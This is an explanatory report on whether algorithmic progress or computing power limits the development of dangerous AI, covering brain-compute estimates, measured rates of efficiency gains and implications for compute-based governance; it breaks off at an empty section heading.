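# Is algorithmic progress, rather than computing power, what limits dangerous AI? The evidence and the options for governance

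## What the question asks

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a given level of ability. Developers also improve their systems by buying more chips and running them for longer. Some researchers think the world already has enough chips and data to build AI far more dangerous than today's, and lacks only the right methods. If they are correct, governments could watch every large data centre and still be surprised by a dangerous system that a new method made possible.

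### How developers build and run a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

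*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the approximation that a language model's training compute is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. One chip working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, would need about 3,000 years for such a run, so developers use tens of thousands of chips at once.

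They spend this much because of scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size, data and training compute and its performance. When training compute increases tenfold, the model's error falls by an amount that engineers can predict fairly well in advance. This pattern has held from small research models up to models a million times larger. But it is an empirical pattern that isn't guaranteed to continue, and it describes technical scores more than usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

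Training has two main stages. In pre-training, which usually takes the most compute, the model learns general patterns from vast amounts of text, images or other data over weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller, targeted datasets and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

Inference means using the finished model to produce answers. It takes compute too, and "reasoning" models use a lot of it because they write out long intermediate steps before answering. But running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and running it takes a few.

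In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This can take very little compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Somebody still has to train the teacher, so distillation spreads existing abilities much more readily than it creates new ones.

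### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Picture a graph with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side. For any one method of training, more compute gives more capability, so the line slopes upward. A better method moves the line to the left, since each level of capability now takes less compute. The size of that shift is the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match the new one. Researchers then define

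effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

Suppose a developer has been training models with 10²⁵ FLOP and finds a method that needs only a tenth as much compute to reach the same capability. The developer can then train an equally capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP, or keep using 10²⁵ FLOP and get a more capable model that the old method would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to produce. In the second case, its effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP.

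Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the saving an access effect and the improvement a performance effect. A discovery that lets a small laboratory match last year's best model also lets the richest company surpass it, provided that both have the discovery. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first, and that smaller actors will follow as the price drops. They measure efficiency in dollars, so their measure includes cheaper chips as well as algorithmic progress, which is measured in operations.

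Algorithmic progress includes better data. Filtering out junk text or writing practice problems for the model lets it reach the same performance with less computing power, just as a better network design does. Epoch AI prefers the name "software progress" for this reason. Where the difference matters, we can distinguish model-side gains, from better architectures and training methods, from data-side gains, from better training data.

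An efficiency figure is always relative to some test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it does, and a model's error at predicting text is a poor guide to whether it can help design a weapon. The difficulty of the test also matters. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) argues that an earlier estimate was low because it used an easy target, the accuracy of a 2012 image classifier.

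The line may also change slope when it moves. An innovation is scale-dependent if its efficiency gain grows with training compute. Epoch AI takes an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it can only be given as a single number for a specific amount of training compute.

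Algorithmic progress can also be divided into catch-up and frontier progress. Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to repeat a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress consists of efficiency gains that let the most capable models do what no model did before. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but acknowledges that this concept combines the two, and that catch-up progress may well be faster. Frontier progress is the kind that matters for when a dangerous capability first appears, while catch-up progress determines how soon everyone else can have it.

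### What counts as dangerous AI

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strong restraints on AI, defines "catastrophically dangerous" systems broadly. A system qualifies if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop another system that can, or if somebody could modify it to do either. "Dangerous AI" has the same meaning here.

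The definition is deliberately broad because a model that could do the work of AI researchers might never hurt anyone itself but still design a successor that does. It could do that research through inference alone, on far fewer chips than its own training took. The definition sets the threshold at the weakest system that could lead to the most destructive one imaginable, rather than at that system itself, so the claim that existing hardware suffices is easier to satisfy. Barnett treats existing systems as below this threshold but admits that nobody knows how to measure whether a given system could set off dangerous development by itself.

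### How two inputs can both be the limit

A binding constraint is an input whose shortage holds back progress, so that more of the other inputs would help little. In a kitchen with ten cooks and one oven, for example, the oven is the binding constraint, and an eleventh cook would not speed up the baking. Dangerous AI may have no single binding constraint, although asking whether algorithms "rather than" computing power limit it implies that there is one.

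The clearest case is research itself. Finding better algorithms takes people (or AI systems) to think up ideas, and it takes experiment compute, the computing power spent on testing those ideas as distinct from training the final model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two with a standard formula from economics. With K for experiment compute and L for research labour, effective research effort is

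F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ sets the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and σ = ½, the inputs are complements and the formula reduces to 2KL/(K + L). One unit of each gives an effort of 1. Multiplying either input by ten while holding the other fixed raises effort to only 1.8, and no further increase in that input can raise it past 2. Multiplying both by ten raises it to 10. Compute and labour both limit effort in this case, because a little more of either helps but most of a large increase in just one is wasted. With σ = 2, the inputs are substitutes. Ten times the labour then raises effort to 4.3, and adding more labour keeps raising it without limit.

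Which case applies to AI research is a contested empirical question. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model to data from four AI companies and got opposite answers. The same reasoning applies to the whole process from research to finished model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list human labour, experiment compute, inference compute, data and training compute as possible bottlenecks, and treat the outcome as depending on how far each input complements the others.

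The effective-compute formula multiplies algorithmic efficiency by training compute, so a tenfold rise in either has the same effect and neither is the sole limit. If the formula holds, the practical question is which is easier to increase.

### Three claims that come apart

People who say that algorithms are the limit often make three claims at once. The sufficiency claim is that existing computing power and data are enough, in principle, to build dangerous AI if somebody knew how. The missing-ideas claim is that a lack of ideas is what delays it. The monitoring claim is that rules on large data centres therefore fail. The forum post *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* shows how easily these claims are confused. It notes that the internet holds more data than a human genome and a lifetime's experience combined, doubts that more hardware would bring existing algorithms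 to human level, and concludes that neither data nor hardware is a limit. But data that would be enough for a perfect learner may be too little for any learner that people know how to build, and hardware may still affect how soon people find better algorithms, even if more of it would not bring today's to human level.

The sufficiency claim can be true while the missing-ideas claim is false. *Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production* offers a quick argument for sufficiency, which is that if a human brain performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, one H100 could run ten minds of equal efficiency. Even if so, finding the brain-like algorithm might take thousands of trial runs, some of them very large, and companies might have plenty of candidate ideas but too few chips to test them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* raises the possibility that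 the most important advances need a lot of compute to demonstrate their worth, in which case compute would still limit the rate of progress.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose dangerous AI requires an insight nobody has had and a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest runs of 2025. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so at that rate a run of that size would be possible in roughly three years. If the insight takes ten years, ideas determine the date, even though the hardware was also insufficient at the start.

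The monitoring claim also does not follow from the other two. "Existing computing power" includes the biggest data centres on Earth. If a new idea made a 10²⁶ FLOP run enough to produce a dangerous system, the developer would still need tens of thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a building that inspectors can find. A rule on large data centres could still stop that run. The rule would stop working only once further progress had reduced the requirement to clusters too small to track.

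Chip monitoring can fail even if computing power is the only limit on dangerous AI. Barnett describes smuggled chips that appear in no records, and distributed training, which spreads one large run over many small clusters that each escape notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can improve a finished model's abilities with extra inference, or adapt it for typically less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. None of these evasions requires new ideas for training models more efficiently, so a failure of data-centre rules would be little evidence of whether ideas or chips are the limit.

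### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability usually start from the growth in chips and then add an assumption about efficiency. A wrong assumption can shift the date a long way. Epoch AI cites a model by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose central estimate for human-level AI was around 2050. That may have been more than a decade too late, largely because Cotra assumed slow algorithmic progress. Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters as much as how fast it is. If chip purchases stalled, a forecaster who thinks new ideas arrive independently of compute would expect AI to keep improving at much of its previous pace, while one who thinks they come from large experiments would expect algorithmic progress to slow too.

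Algorithmic progress makes regulation harder for governments because many rules apply to a model or its developer only above a training compute threshold, a set amount of compute used to train the model. After a tenfold efficiency gain, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has to drop to 10²⁵ to cover the same capability, and it then covers many more developers. At the upper end of the estimates in the *International AI Safety Report*, a given capability could take 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030.

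How worrying that is depends on what algorithmic progress requires. If better algorithms need big experiments, limits on large clusters would slow both training runs and the erosion of the threshold. If a few people with modest hardware can find them, a government that wants lasting restraint has to restrict the research itself. Barnett thinks some such restrictions would be necessary for any pause of more than a few months, and the enforcement he describes includes tracking individual researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work.

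## Whether existing computing power and data are already enough

The argument that the world already has enough hardware starts from the human brain, which can learn to do science, run a company or design a weapon. If we can estimate how much computation a brain performs while learning, we know an amount that is enough for at least one learning method, even if nobody can yet program that method.

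### Thirty years of thinking, in FLOP

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and compared several ways of making the estimate. Carlsmith's most trusted method is based on the brain's mechanisms. A simplified version starts with the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. If each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the whole brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith allows for more uncertainty and finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

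As a cross-check, Carlsmith took parts of the brain whose work machines can already imitate, such as the visual cortex, and scaled up the computation those machines use to the whole brain. This gave weak evidence that the range isn't much too low. Physics gives a rough upper limit, because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain's energy supply is limited. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

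Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so a thirty-year-old's brain has performed roughly

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra arrived at the same figure in 2020, according to *GATE*. One H100, which costs about $30,000, matches this estimate of the brain's speed. It would take thirty years to perform a lifetime of the brain's computation, and a thousand H100s running at full speed would take twelve days. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty lifetimes of computation, and the largest training runs of 2025 used a hundred lifetimes or more.

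These comparisons move a long way with the brain estimate:

| Brain's computation | Thirty years of it | Compared with a 10²⁶ FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (low end of Carlsmith's plausible range) | 10²² FLOP | 10,000 times smaller |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (more likely than not enough) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 times smaller |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (high end of the plausible range) | 10²⁶ FLOP | the same size |
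| 10²¹ FLOP/s (less than a 10% chance of needing more) | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10,000 times larger |

So existing hardware is sufficient across the range Carlsmith finds plausible, though only the largest clusters would be enough at the top of that range. It falls far short of the requirement in the last row. The table could also overstate the computing power needed, because the most efficient way to do what a brain does may not resemble the brain's way.

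Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, not neuroscience, says that these numbers "should be held lightly". They also count only arithmetic, but a computer has to store and move information too, which is often harder. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synapses, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

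### How much data a person needs

People are far more sample-efficient than AI models, meaning that they need far less data to reach a given skill. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is correct for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the ratio is 50,000 for one trained on 10 trillion.

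The gap extends beyond language. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than the teenager, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of growing up in the physical world. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, yet AI models trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one.

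Words are only part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that all the sensory experience of a childhood comes to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has seen only a thousand times as much as a person has. Patel argues that the extra sensory data can't be what makes humans intelligent, because blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. This is persuasive about any one sense but less so about the senses together, since hardly anyone grows up lacking most of them.

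Perhaps models are just too small. Larger ones need less data to reach the same error, and Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, against the brain's 100 trillion synapses. But the scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in their 2022 Chinchilla study suggests that size can't close the gap. It gives a language model's error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the error that remains however large both become. A, B, α and β are constants, with α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. If a developer has divided a fixed amount of training compute between N and D in the best way, then A/N^α equals β/α times B/D^β. Now let the model become infinitely large. A/N^α vanishes, and the developer can shrink the dataset to some smaller D′ without raising the total error, where

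B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, which gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) ≈ 8.5.

An infinitely large model would therefore need only 8.5 times less data, close to Patel's figure of about ten. Nobody has tested the formula near that extreme, but the shortfall is so large that people probably learn differently from current models.

Human learning suggests that data is already plentiful. If a person can become a scientist after 200 million tokens of language, a frontier model's training set holds at least 50,000 times as much as that person needed. The limited stock of human text may hold back current methods, but a learner as efficient as a person would use very little of it.

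### Byrnes and the missing algorithm

Some researchers conclude that developers lack an idea, rather than computing power or data. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) bases this view on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which it describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and consists of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for the brain have to fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, though it hadn't evolved for any of them. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works. Anyone with a correct and complete theory could write a program that does what a cortex does, but so far there are only toy simulations. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple core of intelligence exists and that nobody has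 found it.

Byrnes does not expect large language models (LLMs) to get there. He thinks nearly all their power comes from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge but makes further improvement hard. Humans can go beyond imitation. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language created one, and Byrnes doubts that an LLM would do the same if its training data contained no grammatical language. His example of something LLMs can't do is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

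One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would already have found such an algorithm. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he cites wheeled suitcases as an example of a useful idea that people overlooked for a surprisingly long time.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming graphics card of the time could run an AI as capable as an exceptional human, once developers had spent a few years improving the algorithm. He called 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on the speed required. A commenter objected that graphics cards reach such speeds only when they multiply large, dense tables of numbers. In a brain, most connections are idle at any moment, and a graphics card handles that sort of work much less efficiently.

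By 2025 Byrnes was making a similar guess about training. He expects the new method to need about one gaming card, or at least 1,000 times less training compute than LLMs used in 2022. These figures don't quite agree. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take the graphics card he had in mind in 2023 more than seven years. Ten H100s, which he thinks researchers would use in practice, could do it in about three weeks. The guess also implies that the brain runs at roughly 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Byrnes says the guess comes largely from his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he does not defend it in the essay. The argument from the cortex is much stronger than these hardware numbers, and it would hold even if they were a thousand times too low.

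### Sutskever and the age of research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, also thinks something is missing. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies improved their models mainly by making everything bigger. The summary *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates the next age of research from 2026. Sutskever says this will be research "with big computers". He expects a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do.

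Part of Sutskever's reasoning is that pre-training will run out of data. His deeper reason is that models are much worse than people at generalising, that is, at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the field. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and today's models are an extreme version of the first. This might explain why a model can do brilliantly on hard tests but, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and later bring back the first.

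Evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, and people learn those well too. Sutskever concludes that humans have a better general method of learning. He says he has ideas about what it is but won't discuss them in public, so outsiders can't check them, and his company has raised $3 billion on the premise that such ideas exist. He also says that neurons may do more computing than people think, which is a possible obstacle. In that case the brain would still be evidence that a better method exists, but the method might need more computing power than present hardware can provide.

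### What the lifetime figure leaves out

The estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for thirty years of human thinking leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. A person's childhood may correspond only to the last stage of training, which takes little compute. Patel argues that the genome is too small to store the results of earlier training. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied the settings of the learning process and the goals that guide it, and that each person's brain then does the equivalent of training from scratch.

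That is a good reply about the computation needed for a training run, but it leaves largely open how much is needed to discover what to run. A few megabytes of well-chosen settings may be what AI developers lack. Cotra's 2020 forecast included a scenario in which developers need about 10⁴¹ FLOP to find them, a rough total for all the computation that nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. This is about 10¹⁵ times the computation used in the largest training runs of 2025. Researchers should need far less than natural selection did, because they can reason about designs and study brains, but it is hard to estimate how much less.

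According to *GATE*, Tom Davidson, another forecaster, made a median estimate in 2023 that training human-level AI would take 10³⁶ FLOP, a trillion times the estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime. The two estimates are compatible because Davidson's is for the machine learning of the early 2020s, while the other is for the brain's own method. If both are correct, better algorithms could in principle reduce the requirement a trillionfold. But a developer using present methods would learn almost nothing from the brain's requirement about the size of the training run they would need.

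There is another problem with using the brain as evidence that better methods would need little computing power. People need 50,000 to a million times less data than frontier models, but the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP is only 100 times less computation than 10²⁶. The brain needs little data partly because it does a lot of computation on each piece. Dividing 10²⁴ FLOP by 200 million tokens gives 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per token of language. A model with 5 trillion parameters uses about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per token in training, or less if only some of its parameters are active at a time. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, since much of the brain's computation goes into seeing and moving. Still, a new method that learned from human-sized datasets might do so by using much more computation on each example, and its training runs could be as large as today's.

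### How much more efficient algorithms could become

Little is known about how efficient AI software can eventually become. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, caps the efficiency of algorithms at somewhere between 50 and 10⁸ times its level at the start of 2025. The default is 10⁴ in the table of settings but 10⁵ in the accompanying text. Epoch AI calls the number "highly speculative" and chose it by comparing three rough arguments.

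One argument uses ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. From a theoretical result on how many parameters a model needs to fit its data smoothly, Epoch AI derives a minimum of about 40,000 parameters, and it assumes that 400,000 pieces of image data would be enough to train them. By the usual approximation, training would then take 6 × 40,000 × 400,000 ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP. A leading system used 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the room for improvement would be more than ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Another argument uses the gap between Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP and Cotra's 10²⁴, which is twelve orders of magnitude. The most cautious argument is that efficiency had risen by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and that another four are more likely than not.

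The answer depends heavily on the assumed ceiling on algorithmic progress. Suppose that human-level AI would still have required 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2025. GATE's default ceiling would reduce this to 10³² FLOP at best, a million times the computation used in the largest training runs of that year. The top of its range would reduce it to 10²⁸, still a hundred times too much. On those assumptions, better algorithms alone could not make existing hardware sufficient. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a ceiling of about 13 orders of magnitude, which would reduce the requirement to about 10²³ FLOP, less than the estimated computation a human brain performs in a lifetime.

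Forethought's estimate starts from the same 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime, so it can't independently support the argument from the brain. Epoch AI's ceiling applies to the current paradigm of deep learning, so Byrnes could accept it and still expect a different kind of algorithm to do better.

### Whether current methods could be enough

Dangerous AI also includes a system that can substantially help to build a more dangerous one, and such a system could require much less than a whole human mind, which has been the comparison so far. It might need to read every public program on the internet to learn to write good code, and still become an excellent AI researcher.

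As Patel describes it, AI companies are counting on roughly this. Training an AI to do office work takes far more data than training a person. For each skill, hundreds of experts write examples and grading rules, and the model then makes hundreds or thousands of practice attempts at each task. But a company pays for this once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. That much practice would take a person decades, whereas a model can practise on thousands of chips at once. For jobs that practice can't cover, the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency.

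Scaling has worked so far, and there is little hard evidence that it will stop working soon, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Sutskever and Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, nevertheless both doubt that it can produce human-level AI. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that AI companies have no reason to gamble on a new approach while larger LLMs keep getting better. If progress did stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try the alternatives they already have.

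How far larger LLMs can go probably depends on the kind of work. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, and a model can practise against the checker. Founding a company offers no such feedback. AI research lies in between, since an experiment gives a clear score but somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. Patel expects many jobs to keep producing problems unlike anything in the training data, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He leaves open whether AIs without human sample efficiency can solve the remaining problems of AI research. If they can, the strong form of the missing-ideas claim is wrong, because companies could reach dangerous AI by continuing what they are doing, with any further insight coming from the AIs.

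### Possible, but when and by what route?

If Carlsmith's central estimate is about right, someone with the right method could train a mind as capable as a person's on present hardware, but that method may be very hard to find. Carlsmith says explicitly that this does not mean such systems will arrive soon. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new paradigm was 5 to 25 years away, and Sutskever gave 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a human. Neither derived his range from the brain's computation, and both ranges are so wide that they could be used to support almost any policy.

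Alexander estimates the wait for the next breakthrough with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the latest breakthrough is *a* years old, the chance of another equally large one within *t* years is t/(a + t). LLMs go back to the transformer of 2017, so in 2026 the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important paradigm within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% at about five years. He thinks the growing number of AI researchers will shorten these waits. These are weak forecasts because the rule uses only the age of the field's last breakthrough, but they do show that even if AI needs a new paradigm, the wait may not be long.

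How long it would take to get from the breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at essentially everything, is just as uncertain. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Alexander attributes most of that delay to building up computing power, which companies now have. Byrnes expects that once the new paradigm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take 30 person-years of work or less. A critic in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* finds this implausible, because the first working version of any paradigm is usually inefficient, and developers would combine it with LLMs and run it on the biggest clusters available. The critic imagines a stage at which the new method still needs 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year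 before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

If a human lifetime of brain computation takes 10²⁴ FLOP, that intermediate stage would take 10²⁷ FLOP, up to ten times as much as the largest training runs of 2025. Byrnes's version would take ten H100s, which fit in a single rack. The example of the brain is equally consistent with both.

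## How fast algorithms reduce the computing power needed

How soon a small group could copy the first dangerous system depends largely on the rate of algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Take a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, about half of what GPT-4's training used. Three years later, the requirement would be:

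| Annual fall | Compute needed after three years | Time on one H100 at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 years |
| 3× | 10²⁵ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 12 years |
| 10× | 10²⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 10²² FLOP | 4 months |
| 60× | 10²⁵ ÷ 216,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 13 hours |

Real runs take two or three times as long, because chips rarely work at full speed. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by 3× a year, a developer would still need a few hundred chips to finish in a month. At 60× a year, one chip would finish in a day or two.

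### Following the cheapest model

The simplest way to measure how fast the required compute falls is to choose a capability level, such as a certain score on a test, and find the first model that reached it. The next step is to find each later model that reached the same level with less training compute than any before it. On a graph of compute against release date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, these models form a falling line, and its slope gives the annual rate.

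Aaron Scher, of Barnett's institute (MIRI), did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took capability scores from an index that combines several tests and drew a separate line for each level of the index. The median slope was 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was about 60× a year because some lines were extremely steep, including one with a slope of 30,000× a year.

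The method needs each model's release date, test score and training compute. Companies often keep training compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a few years, so each trend line may rest on only two or three models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year, so it is more likely that xAI had used more compute than it needed.

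### Fitting a formula to many models

The other method uses all the models, including those that set no record. Researchers write down a formula for how performance depends on compute and date, and a computer finds the constants that fit best. *Algorithmic progress in language models* did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Its formula is the Chinchilla scaling law with one change: parameters and training tokens become more useful every year. In year Y, a model with N parameters performs as though it had

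N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

parameters, where Y₀ is a reference year and α′ is the rate of improvement. Tokens improve in the same way at a rate β′. Since training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2/(α′ + β′) years. The best fit was a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report* gives nearly the same range, 2× to 6×.

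The effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate, mainly because training runs grew while algorithms improved. Suppose each year's models use five times as much compute as the previous year's and score five points higher. The extra compute might explain all five points, or better algorithms might explain half of them, and the data would look the same. Researchers can separate the two causes only by using models that break the pattern, such as small recent ones. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula. When they pooled the ten that predicted best, the interval for the halving time widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The fitted trend also implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no gain of even 10,000-fold appears in the data.

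Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found another way to separate the causes. They combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, C, and then assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, so that only the compute differed. The average was k = 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

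The estimate of k comes from just twelve models in three Llama families. The Llama 2 models alone imply progress of 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20×, and the researchers couldn't explain the gap. The formula also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which isn't true of the transformer.

### What the estimates are

| Source | Method | Annual fall in compute | Interval |
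|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Formula, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%); 1.5× to 64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | Formula | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), models with the best algorithms | Formula | 9× | 3× to 40× across model families |
| Scher for MIRI (2025) | Cheapest model, 2023–2025 | Median 16×, weighted mean about 60× | None given |
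| Scher for MIRI (2025), overall guess for the next year | Judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI (2026), best guess | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The estimate in the first row stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. Ho, who also led that study, now guesses 10× a year for all training compute, though he admits that this figure could easily change. He is also uneasy that it implies a roughly millionfold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out nearly six years apart and have fairly similar designs. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data and larger training runs. In one direct comparison, a recent OpenAI model did much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge after using the same amount of training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

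Epoch AI has not published a newer annual rate. Its running list of work on the subject, *AI software progress*, does not give one, and neither does its dashboard *Trends in AI*, which was updated in November 2026.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate, mainly for inference. It pools four studies and arrives at 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gives priority to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the price of reaching a fixed test score. That price fell 5× to 10× a year, or about 3× after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. Inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips. It doesn't reliably indicate how much computing power training requires, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer.

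### Laboratories with better algorithms than others

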